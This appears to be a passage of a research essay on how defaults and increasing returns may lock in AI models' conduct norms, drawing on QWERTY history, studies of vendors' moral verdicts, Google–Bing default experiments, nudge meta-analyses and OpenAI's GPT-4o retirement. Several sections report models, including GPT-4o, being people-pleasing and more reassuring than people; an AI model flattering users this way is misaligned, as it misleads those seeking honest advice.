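The standard example of this process is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its metal typebars from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars and so didn't need the QWERTY arrangement. One rival layout, the "Ideal", had a single row containing ten letters that can form over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

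David explains this by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which its teachers had adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. He identifies three conditions that locked QWERTY in. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter is useful only with a typist who knows its layout. The second is economies of scale across the whole system, since every office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY a better skill to learn, and every typist who learned it made the machine a better purchase. The third is "quasi-irreversibility of investment", meaning that investments are hard to reverse. Typists could not easily retrain, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards at falling cost, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

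August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival to the QWERTY layout in 1932, and Apple's IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard to a version of theirs. David doubted that many people would use the switch. Users of that computer already had the alternative, so the remaining obstacle was the effort of learning to type again.

Researchers disagree about how much anyone lost by this. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that these experiments were dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated about 10%. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay 2013) goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants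 were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

Puffert accepts that switching would now cost more than it is worth, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons made QWERTY dominant. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have taught their own customers to type, but didn't show that this happened. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets lock in bad products, but it is still a plausible case of an early lead that reinforced itself while rivals were for sale.

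### What could make a norm more attractive as it spreads

Unlike a typist, who benefits when other people use the same keyboard, the woman who asks an AI model about her boyfriend gains nothing when other people also read that their feelings are valid. If the gentle norm has increasing returns, the vendors and deployers who choose it probably get them, because its popularity makes it cheaper to build or safer to offer.

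Shared tests could have this effect. Suppose most developers score advice with the same automated judge, which scores gentle replies higher. A blunt model would do badly in every comparison until its developer built a different judge and persuaded others to trust it. As more developers use the common judge, its scores become more useful for comparing models, and a developer loses more by using a different one. Building a new judge does not seem very hard, since Kumar and colleagues set up their own, but persuading the rest of the industry to accept it might be harder.

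Developers may also train new models on replies written by existing ones. This saves the cost of commissioning examples, but the new model may acquire the old one's manner along with its abilities. When Kumar and colleagues compared Olmo's stages of training, they found that example replies did the most to make it reassuring. If gentle models write most of the replies that developers can obtain cheaply, a gentle manner becomes the cheapest to train. But van Nuenen found that the same models write blunter advice when told to imitate Reddit, so the cost advantage of gentleness is smaller than it looks.

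Developer tools seem a weaker source of returns for a norm of this kind. A dating app that displays advice on a screen works equally well whether the advice is to talk or to leave. Other software might depend on a model refusing in certain words or asking before it acts, and break if the model behaves differently. That dependence resembles David's technical interrelatedness.

Regulation fits Arthur's model most closely. If common practice sets the standard of care, as in the earlier example of the dating companies, each company that adopts the gentle norm makes it a little safer for the rest. Past some number of adopters, even a company that would prefer to give blunt advice does better to give gentle advice, just as an S adopter eventually chooses A. This lock-in could be strong, but a legislature could end it with a single rule protecting companies that depart from common practice, much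 faster than anyone could retrain the world's typists.

These are reasons to expect some increasing returns, but they don't establish how large the returns are. The size matters because, as the change from 0.1 to 0.001 showed, the same mechanism can settle a contest within a few hundred choices or hardly affect it over millions.

### Feedback between users and models

Increasing returns may also arise because a model changes what its users want. Developers train models on human preferences, but people who talk to models may have absorbed some of those preferences from earlier models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop can entrench beliefs, even false ones.

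Their mathematical version has one AI and N − 1 human users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements and reports an overall belief to the AI. The AI combines the reports, weighting each by λ1, and announces the result, which each user weights by λ2. The users treat the AI's announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. So they count their own opinions twice and report the inflated confidence to the AI, which announces it again.

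Confidence passes around the loop from the AI to N − 1 users, who each multiply it by λ2, and returns to the AI multiplied by λ1, so one round trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is at most 1, fresh measurements outweigh the recycled confidence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

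The team also simulated the loop, using the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 artificial people and an "authority" they consulted repeatedly. The artificial people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority formed its view from theirs. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one extreme. This shows that the loop can narrow opinion in principle, but the result may reflect the language model more than it reflects people. The researchers also told the artificial people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence.

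Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned abruptly downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. To check whether this only reflected a change in who was using the service, they followed its most active users individually. All six of these analyses pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

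None of this directly concerns norms of conduct. The mathematical model is about facts, and no measurement could show that a gentle reply is correct. The model also has only one AI, so it does not cover cases where users of different vendors' models hear different things. But if the mechanism applied to advice, it would matter a great deal to the default claim. People who have read gentle replies for years may come to prefer them, and may then reward them when they work as graders. Their preference would be sincere, but they might have formed a different one under a different default. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that graders often make up an answer on the spot, which makes this more plausible, since such an answer is presumably easy to influence.

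### Do vendors' models agree?

Models from different vendors often disagree on everyday moral questions, whereas we would expect them to behave alike if increasing returns were already pushing vendors towards a single set of norms. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. In one post, a woman had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Two models blamed the writer, two blamed the sister, two blamed neither and one blamed both.

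The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. No two models scored above 0.33. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku scored 0.85 and 0.89 against their own repeated answers, so random variation can't explain why they disagreed with each other. GPT-4 agreed about as well with the Reddit crowd (0.34) as with any other model.

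These low figures exaggerate how far apart the big vendors were. Three of the seven models were small open ones with unusual verdicts. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, while Mistral mostly blamed both parties or neither. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku found the writer blameless in 86.9% of posts and Google's PaLM 2 did so in 88.1%. Those two must have agreed on at least 75% of the posts, yet their alpha was only 0.33, because alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance when both models usually clear the writer. They disagreed about which posts were exceptions, but their strong shared tendency to side with the writer may matter more for a question about norms.

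Some apparent disagreement may also come from how researchers ask. In a follow-up, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 2,939 dilemmas. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view, without changing the conflict, altered 24.3% of verdicts. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. A given model reached the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in only 35.7% of cases. A ranking of vendors by strictness could therefore look quite different with another questionnaire.

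Larger and more recent comparisons still find differences. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of them. Some disagreement was likely, since 12 models make 66 pairs and the scenarios were meant to be hard, but most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total. The study links high disagreement to problems in OpenAI's published rulebook, including principles that contradict each other in particular cases. A shared written standard would not make models behave alike where the standard is unclear.

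*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 requests each, all involving a conflict of values. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 complied fully with between 93 and 100 of the requests. Llama 3.3 complied with 57 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35, mostly because they asked a clarifying question instead. Four vendors, two American and two Chinese, had arrived at nearly the same behaviour, but whatever pressure there is to conform did not stop Anthropic, a leading vendor, from releasing a model that behaved very differently.

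The models are more alike in manner than in their verdicts. The three leading models that Kumar and colleagues tested, each from a different vendor, were all far more reassuring than people. Increasing returns could have produced this similarity, but so could a common cause. If each vendor separately rewards replies that please people as they read them, all the vendors will end up with gentle models even if none gains anything from the others' choices. The two explanations differ in what should happen if one vendor switches to blunt advice. If the cause is increasing returns, that vendor should do worse the more of its rivals remain gentle. If it is a common cause, the vendor's success should depend on how its own users like the advice, and its rivals' manner should matter only as competition for those users.

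## Why people keep a default they could change

Many users never compare their options, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model. Those who do compare may stay for reasons that don't depend on how many other people use the product. The woman who asks about her boyfriend might keep the gentle adviser for any of five reasons.

A user may prefer a blunter adviser, but not enough to accept the switching cost, meaning the money, time and effort it takes to open a new account and tell her story again. She may also keep the default through inattention, if she would switch after thinking about it but never thinks about it. She may be mistaken about the alternative, perhaps expecting a blunt model to be crude. She may read the default as a recommendation, assuming that the vendor chose this manner because experts think it best. Or she may like the gentle replies.

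Someone who sees only that she keeps using the app can't tell which reason applies. But the reason should affect whether she switches when the alternative becomes cheaper or easier to reach.

| Reason for staying | If the alternative becomes cheaper or easier to reach |
|---|---|
| Switching cost | People who prefer the alternative leave once moving costs them less than they gain |
| Inattention | Nothing happens until something makes people consider the choice |
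| Mistaken belief | A large enough discount persuades people to try it, and some stay after the discount ends |
| Default read as a recommendation | Little happens while people trust the recommendation, and a low price may even look like a sign of poor quality |
| Real preference | People who only slightly prefer the default leave, then return when the discount ends |

Someone who keeps a default because of a mistaken belief and someone who weakly prefers it may both switch for a discount, so they look alike until it ends. To separate these reasons, an experiment should pay some people to switch and later stop paying them. It should also require other people to choose without payment, which removes inattention but leaves their beliefs unchanged.

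People in the same population can keep a default for different reasons. According to Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023), many people keep the web browser that came with their device. Some may not realise there is a default (a form of inattention), while others may not know how to change it (a switching cost).

### Paying people to leave Google

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates most of these reasons. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches and pays $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. Google says that people choose it for its quality and that competitors are only a click away.

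In spring 2024, the researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The results cover the 1,461 people who clearly had one main search engine, Google or Microsoft's Bing, and kept the extension installed to the end. About 96% of them used Google.

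The researchers divided the Google users at random into a control group, whose habits hardly changed, and three others.

People in the Active Choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received step-by-step help in setting it. This removed inattention and nearly all the effort of switching. Only 1.2% of the Google users, about two of 149, moved to Bing. Among the Bing users, 14% moved to Google, but there were only 32 Bing users in the group.

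The Switch Bonus group could earn money by using Bing for 14 days, after which everyone had to choose a default again without payment. When the offer was $10, 58% of the Google users switched, and 33% of those then chose to keep Bing. Apart from the money they had already earned, they differed from the Active Choice group only in having used Bing for two weeks, so many Google users must have underestimated how much they would like it.

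During the two weeks, Bing's share of searches was higher among people offered more money: 31% for $1, 64% for $10 and 74% for $25. Many people were therefore close to indifferent between the two search engines, though roughly a quarter of searches stayed with Google even among those offered $25.

The researchers offered people in the Default Change group $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days. 81% accepted, and the researchers did not intervene after the two days were up. Among those who made the change, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those still using Bing why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

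Part of the 46% must reflect the same discovery that Bing was better than expected. Members of the Switch Bonus group had to choose again when their payments ended. Among those who had accepted the offer and met its terms, Bing's share was 35% in the last week of the experiment. The 11-percentage-point gap is a rough measure of how many people stayed with Bing only because nobody asked them to choose. It may be too low, because the two-day offer attracted more people, presumably including some who were more attached to Google and had more reason to go back.

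### Small switching costs and frequent inattention

To turn these results into estimates, Allcott and colleagues use a model in which a person leaves a default only if two conditions hold. The person must be paying attention, and the alternative must seem better by more than the cost of switching. If φ is the share of people who never pay attention, and S is the share who would find switching worthwhile if they did, the alternative's long-run market share is

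(1 − φ) × S

Allcott and colleagues estimate that φ is 34%, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. The other two-thirds of users have an 82% chance of considering the question in any two-week period. The estimated switching cost is 0.4 cents per two weeks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That figure spreads the one-time nuisance of switching over all future use, so the nuisance itself may be larger. At an interest rate of 5% a year, for example, 0.4 cents every two weeks is equivalent to a one-off cost of about $2, which is still small.

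Inattention holds back only people who would otherwise switch, which is why making everyone choose moved hardly anyone away from Google even though a third of users never pay attention. If 3 users in 100 would rather have the other search engine, an inattention rate of 34% keeps about 1 of them from switching, and if 70 would, it keeps about 24. The first case resembles Google users, who mostly preferred Google or thought they did. Once the experiment had moved them to Bing, many more had a reason to leave, so their inattention had a larger effect.

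Allcott and colleagues reject the explanation that people ignore their search engine because they sensibly judge that the choice isn't worth their time. If that were the reason, people who strongly preferred Google would have noticed that they were using Bing and gone back. The Default Change group should then have ended up much like the Switch Bonus group, but it did not.

The experiment also tested whether people had mistaken beliefs about Bing. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the worst ones at the top. After two weeks, these people rated the relevance of Bing's results only slightly lower than they had before trying it. Google users had therefore expected Bing to be almost as bad as the reversed version. However, reversing the order lowered Bing's later market share by only 3.4 points, an effect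 too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

Trying Bing may have done more than correct people's mistaken beliefs about it. In the exit survey, where participants could give more than one reason, 66% of the Switch Bonus participants who had kept Bing said it was better than they expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Getting used to a product can change what a person likes without correcting any error. Allcott and colleagues include both learning and habituation under perceived quality, because both make people more likely to stay, but the two have different implications for an AI norm. Someone who tries a blunt adviser and finds it kinder than she feared has learned something about it, while someone who only gets used to it might have got just as used to a gentle one.

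The experiment can't show how many people read a default as a recommendation. Someone may think Google is better partly because so many browsers come with it, and the model would treat that as a belief about quality. Making this person choose would not remove the belief, so the small effect in the Active Choice group doesn't rule out that people read defaults this way.

### How far the search results apply

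Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop browsers, and they warn that switching could be harder on phones and in the search bars built into operating systems. Their participants were also more educated, richer and more often white than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually responsive to small payments or good with computers. Few participants probably used a computer managed by an employer for the study, where changing a default can be harder.

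The Default Change group also differs from people who encounter a new default in ordinary life. Its members agreed to use Bing, changed the setting themselves and were paid $10, which presumably made them more aware of the default than someone whose new laptop came with it. On the other hand, the 46% excludes people who refused the offer. With them included, Bing's share settled at about 40%.

Researchers may soon have better evidence from phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment with fifteen conditions on desktops and iPhones. In one condition, participants run a small program that sets the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo as their default, so they don't have to find the setting themselves. In others, they choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out. The researchers have begun collecting data and plan to check later whether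 any changes last.

### What choice screens can do

Regulators like choice screens because they make people pick a product instead of receiving a preselected one. A choice screen should help competitors a great deal if people keep the default mainly because they are inattentive or find switching a nuisance, but much less if they keep it because of what they believe or prefer.

*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares measures that regulators imposed on Google in three places. The measures reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten points in Russia and Turkey. The differences came partly from how many users the measures covered and from local market conditions. One such condition may be that Russians already knew Yandex, a strong domestic search engine, and so had fewer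 of the mistaken beliefs that a choice screen leaves uncorrected.

The design of the European screen may also have limited its effect. According to Decarolis and colleagues, the first version appeared from April 2019 when people opened Google's app store after an update. It let them add other search apps to the ones already on the phone, so someone who picked a competitor still had Google's app. Kandula and colleagues report that in Mozilla's experiments on simulated devices, the order and presentation of options affected which browser people chose. Behavior on a simulated device is weak evidence of what people do on their own phones, but the result is a reason not to treat all choice screens as the same policy.

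Allcott and colleagues used their model to predict how several policies would affect the American desktop market, where Bing's share in the model starts at 11%.

| Policy | Predicted change in market share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Small benefit |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person per year |
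| Bing as the default, then a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | Bing gains 13 points | Benefit of $6 per person per year |

Changing the default has by far the largest effect on market share, but mostly because it leaves people with a search engine they don't want. A delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm because people try Bing before they decide.

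The default claim requires that most use would have gone elsewhere under a different default, and the prediction for a Bing default helps test this. If Bing started at 11% and gained 39 points, Google would still have about half of the market, so web search would be on the borderline of meeting the condition. People who looked only at Google's present market share would probably have guessed how much of it the default explained based on their opinion of Google.

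### Defaults in other settings

In the best-known study of defaults, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) examined a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose sharply, and many of the new employees kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had preselected. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, so preference is a poor explanation for why the new ones kept it. Allcott and colleagues cite the study as evidence of inattention, but Madrian and Shea thought that employees also took the default as investment advice from the company.

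A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Under a standard conversion, a d of 0.68 means that if half of people pick one of two options when it isn't the default, about 77% will pick it when it is.

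The effects varied widely between studies. Defaults worked better for consumer products than for environmental choices. They also worked better when people took them as the designer's recommendation or as what they already had. The finding about recommendations fits Madrian and Shea's suggestion about investment advice, and it means the same preselected option could have a stronger effect when it comes from a vendor people trust.

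*Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of results in default studies showed no effect and 3.5% showed an effect in the wrong direction. One experiment tested the same default on 11 groups of participants and found a significant effect in 10 of them, but d ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. On the conversion above, the default would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 59% in the least responsive group and 84% in the most responsive. In another study, sending people a prearranged appointment for a colonoscopy lowered attendance by 22% compared with asking them to book their own.

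### The dispute over publication bias

These averages may be too high because researchers and journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones. Suppose ten teams test a weak default on small samples. By chance, two find a large effect and eight find little or nothing. If only those two publish, anyone who averages the published studies will conclude that the default is powerful.

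This problem led to an argument in 2022 over a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It combined 447 results on "nudges", which change how people encounter a choice without removing any options. Defaults are one kind of nudge, but so are reminders and clearer labels. The average effect size was 0.43.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, corrected the same data for publication bias using three methods and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. In a separate reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined several correction methods, weighting each by how well it predicted the data. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study. Their estimates for each kind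 of nudge follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Changing how a choice is structured, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
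| Giving assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

The title of the second reply is easy to misread. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance, but their results for the group that includes defaults were inconclusive. When they used only the most precise results, they found weak evidence of an effect in that group. The intervals are wide enough to include both no average effect and quite a large one.

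Szaszi and colleagues are pessimistic about nudges but make an exception for defaults, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Publication bias could have inflated the average in that meta-analysis too. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, gives an average of 0.58 for defaults, but this is also inconclusive because it comes from only 14 results and has an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

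Other critics doubt that the corrected averages mean much. *Meaningless Means #1*, a 2022 post by Joe, Leif and Uri on their blog Data Colada, examines the smallest and largest effects on food choices in the Mertens data. The smallest came from moving vegetarian dishes to a separate part of a menu. The largest came from serving bigger portions of pasta, which led people to eat more of it. We learn little about either effect from an average that combines such different interventions. The post also notes that far more people are organ donors where donation is the default, and suggests that researchers may avoid studying large default effects because everyone already knows about them. In that case, the published studies could understate the effect of defaults.

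Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the assumption, built into the corrections for publication bias, that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects were positive, which under that assumption implies that many negative results are missing. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any negative results were left unpublished. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

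According to the same post's calculation, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, even under the critics' models. But this average would be positive for any spread-out bell curve centred on zero, because it includes only the positive half. The calculation is good evidence that some nudges work, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular nudge will.

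Studies that avoid selective publication are more informative. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of 126 trials, including every trial run by two large American nudge units, published or not. The average nudge changed the target behaviour by 8%, or 6.4% after a later correction, compared with 21% in a review of academic publications. Studies with plans registered in advance had an average effect of 0.23, about half the figure from Mertens and colleagues. These results cover many kinds of nudge, so they don't give a corrected figure for defaults, but they make it unlikely that publication bias is a minor problem.

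Much of the case for defaults holds up against this criticism because it doesn't depend on an average across experiments. Allcott and colleagues registered their plan in February 2024, the month before they began collecting data, and specified how they would present the main results. Selective publication might still affect which experiments we hear about, but it can't explain why the Default Change group in this experiment behaved so differently from the control group. The results show that a default can keep people from switching even when switching takes almost no effort.

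In one experiment on search engines, about 1% of people switched when they had to choose, while nearly half of those who accepted a new default still used it two months later. The effect depended on how many people would have preferred another search engine and whether they had ever tried it, and both may be different for AI advice. So neither 46% nor 0.68 can be used as an estimate of the share of users who keep a vendor's setting because it is the default. To measure that share, a vendor could randomly assign some users a blunter default, ask others to choose a manner after trying both, and count how many in each group still have each manner a few months later.

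## What users and deployers of AI models choose

No AI vendor seems to have published an experiment of that kind, so the evidence comes from company announcements, records of what developers buy, and counts of models shared online. Users and deployers have to be considered separately because a deployer can usually pick any vendor's model, while an app's users get whatever models the app's owner provides.

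### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Until August 2025, most people who used ChatGPT talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) describes its manner as complacent and people-pleasing. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from the app, though developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave no notice and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

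Users protested on Reddit. One said they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with that use. OpenAI had also just announced its norm against telling people whether to leave a boyfriend. Willison cites Professor Casey Fiesler's point that more caution about such questions may be right, but that people who already relied on the model for advice could feel a sudden loss. The woman in the running example might have got a new model and a new norm within weeks, without choosing either.

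On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The first reason is a switching cost, and the second is a preference. Inattention can't explain the protest, because the protesters had noticed the change.

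On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models let people select a friendly style or increase the warmth. The remaining fans objected again. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a live podcast with Altman received thousands of messages about the model, and that some users were trying to rebuild it through the API.

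### What the 0.1% can show

Most users used GPT-4o when it was the default, but within six months of losing that place it was the daily choice of only 0.1% of users. This drop is consistent with the claim that most people keep the default, but OpenAI's figure doesn't separate people who stayed with the new default from people who had no alternative to it in the app. Free users couldn't select GPT-4o after August, so their absence from the 0.1% isn't evidence of inertia.

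OpenAI's published figure of 0.1% is a share of all users, but only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and OpenAI didn't say what share of its daily users pay. If 5% do, the 0.1% amounts to 2% of those who could choose the model, and if 10% do, it amounts to 1%. These percentages of paying users are only illustrative, but the share among people with a choice could easily be ten or twenty times the published figure.

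Even 2% is small, which could have several causes. Paying users had to pick GPT-4o from a menu, while the newer model appeared automatically. Some may have meant to switch back but never did. OpenAI says the August complaints shaped both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so others may have found GPT-5.2 warm enough by then. A count of daily use also misses most occasional users, since someone who opened GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted on one day in seven.

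The number of people the percentage represents is also uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. That estimate may be low for a service with 700 million weekly users, so more than 100,000 people may have lost the model.

Altman's plan to watch usage also worked against GPT-4o from the start. OpenAI stopped making the model the default and limited it to paying users, which was bound to reduce its use, and then cited low use as a reason to retire it. A vendor that retires models based on usage will tend to remove those it has already stopped promoting. Complaints can still change a default that few people leave, however. By protesting, a small group of subscribers got GPT-4o back for six months and, by OpenAI's account, influenced the manner of the models that replaced it.

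GPT-4o itself began as a case of lock-in by default and ended closer to one where no alternative was possible. Between August and February, paying users could use the model, but most didn't. After February, nobody could use it in ChatGPT, and outsiders couldn't host a copy because its weights are private. People could still imitate its manner with another model, so the norm of warmth outlasted the model best known for it.

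### Automatic selection of reasoning models

A cleaner comparison comes from the same week in August 2025. A reasoning model does extra computation before it answers, which makes it slower and often better at hard questions. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to find it on a menu with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. With GPT-5, the choice became automatic and depended on the question. Altman then published figures, quoted in Willison (2025), on how many people used a reasoning model on a given day.

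| Users | Before automatic selection | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The Plus subscribers are the more informative group because they paid for the service and could choose reasoning models from a menu. On a typical day, 93% of them used none. When the software began choosing the model for them, their use of reasoning models more than tripled. Willison takes the figures as a sign that few people had ever used the menu to move up from GPT-4o.

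Some of the increase may have other causes. Altman gave the figures within days of the launch, when people were presumably trying out the new model, and in another post that Willison (2025) quotes, he said OpenAI was doubling the usage limits for Plus subscribers. The two columns also measure different things, because people who used a reasoning model before August had asked for one, while afterwards the software might have picked it for someone who would have preferred a quick answer. The figures are good evidence that a default can determine which model people use, but weaker evidence that the earlier default kept people from something they wanted.

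OpenAI later removed automatic selection of reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, according to a release note dated 11 December 2025. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a saving that OpenAI hoped people wouldn't notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* offers another explanation, that reasoning can take minutes and most users don't want to wait. OpenAI had already added a button that let users cut the reasoning short and get an answer at once.

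If The Decoder is right, many of the people who never touched the old menu were happy with the default. A fall in the use of reasoning after December wouldn't show whether people preferred the fast model, because those who forget to switch and those who dislike waiting would both stay with it. The number of people who pressed the button would be better evidence, since pressing it means deliberately leaving the default. OpenAI doesn't seem to have released that number.

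### Personality settings and custom instructions

The best evidence about norms of conduct, as opposed to speed or reasoning ability, would be how people use ChatGPT's own settings. These let someone choose a base style, adjust warmth and enthusiasm, or write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. The woman who wants blunter advice could ask for it there once, without changing vendors or learning anything technical.

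OpenAI describes these settings but doesn't appear to have published how many people use them, and there seems to be no such figure for Claude or Gemini either. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence on users. A low figure could mean that people like the default or that they have never considered changing it, so it would also help to know what share of people who open the settings page change nothing.

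OpenAI keeps changing the default. In May 2026, it gave all ChatGPT users a new standard model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with more personalisation and fewer emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paying users could keep the previous model for a limited time. The arrangement most likely to persist through such changes is that OpenAI chooses the model's style and most people receive it.

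### Which models deployers build on

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all of them depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30, mostly products for building business agents, explicitly let customers choose between model vendors. By contrast, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot supports only OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically, so its customers don't choose a model.

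This counts products, not use, and it leaves out small developers, because an agent qualified only if it attracted heavy public interest or came from a large or otherwise significant company. Three model families might dominate such a list because deployers never reconsider their choice, because the three are better, or because a large company finds it easier to justify a famous supplier. The Index doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that the norms a user encounters often depend on two decisions that others make: the vendor's choice of default and the deployer's choice of vendor.

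### How often developers switch

Most evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface, so moving between them takes little technical work. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text roughly the length of a short word) of OpenRouter's traffic. A team from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z conducted the study, and OpenRouter benefits if developers believe they need many models.

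Open-weight models grew to about a third of the traffic by late 2025. The share of weekly tokens going to Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight use at the start of the period, but by the end no open model had more than a quarter. Use of new models also persisted after their first weeks, which suggests that developers were doing more than trying them out.

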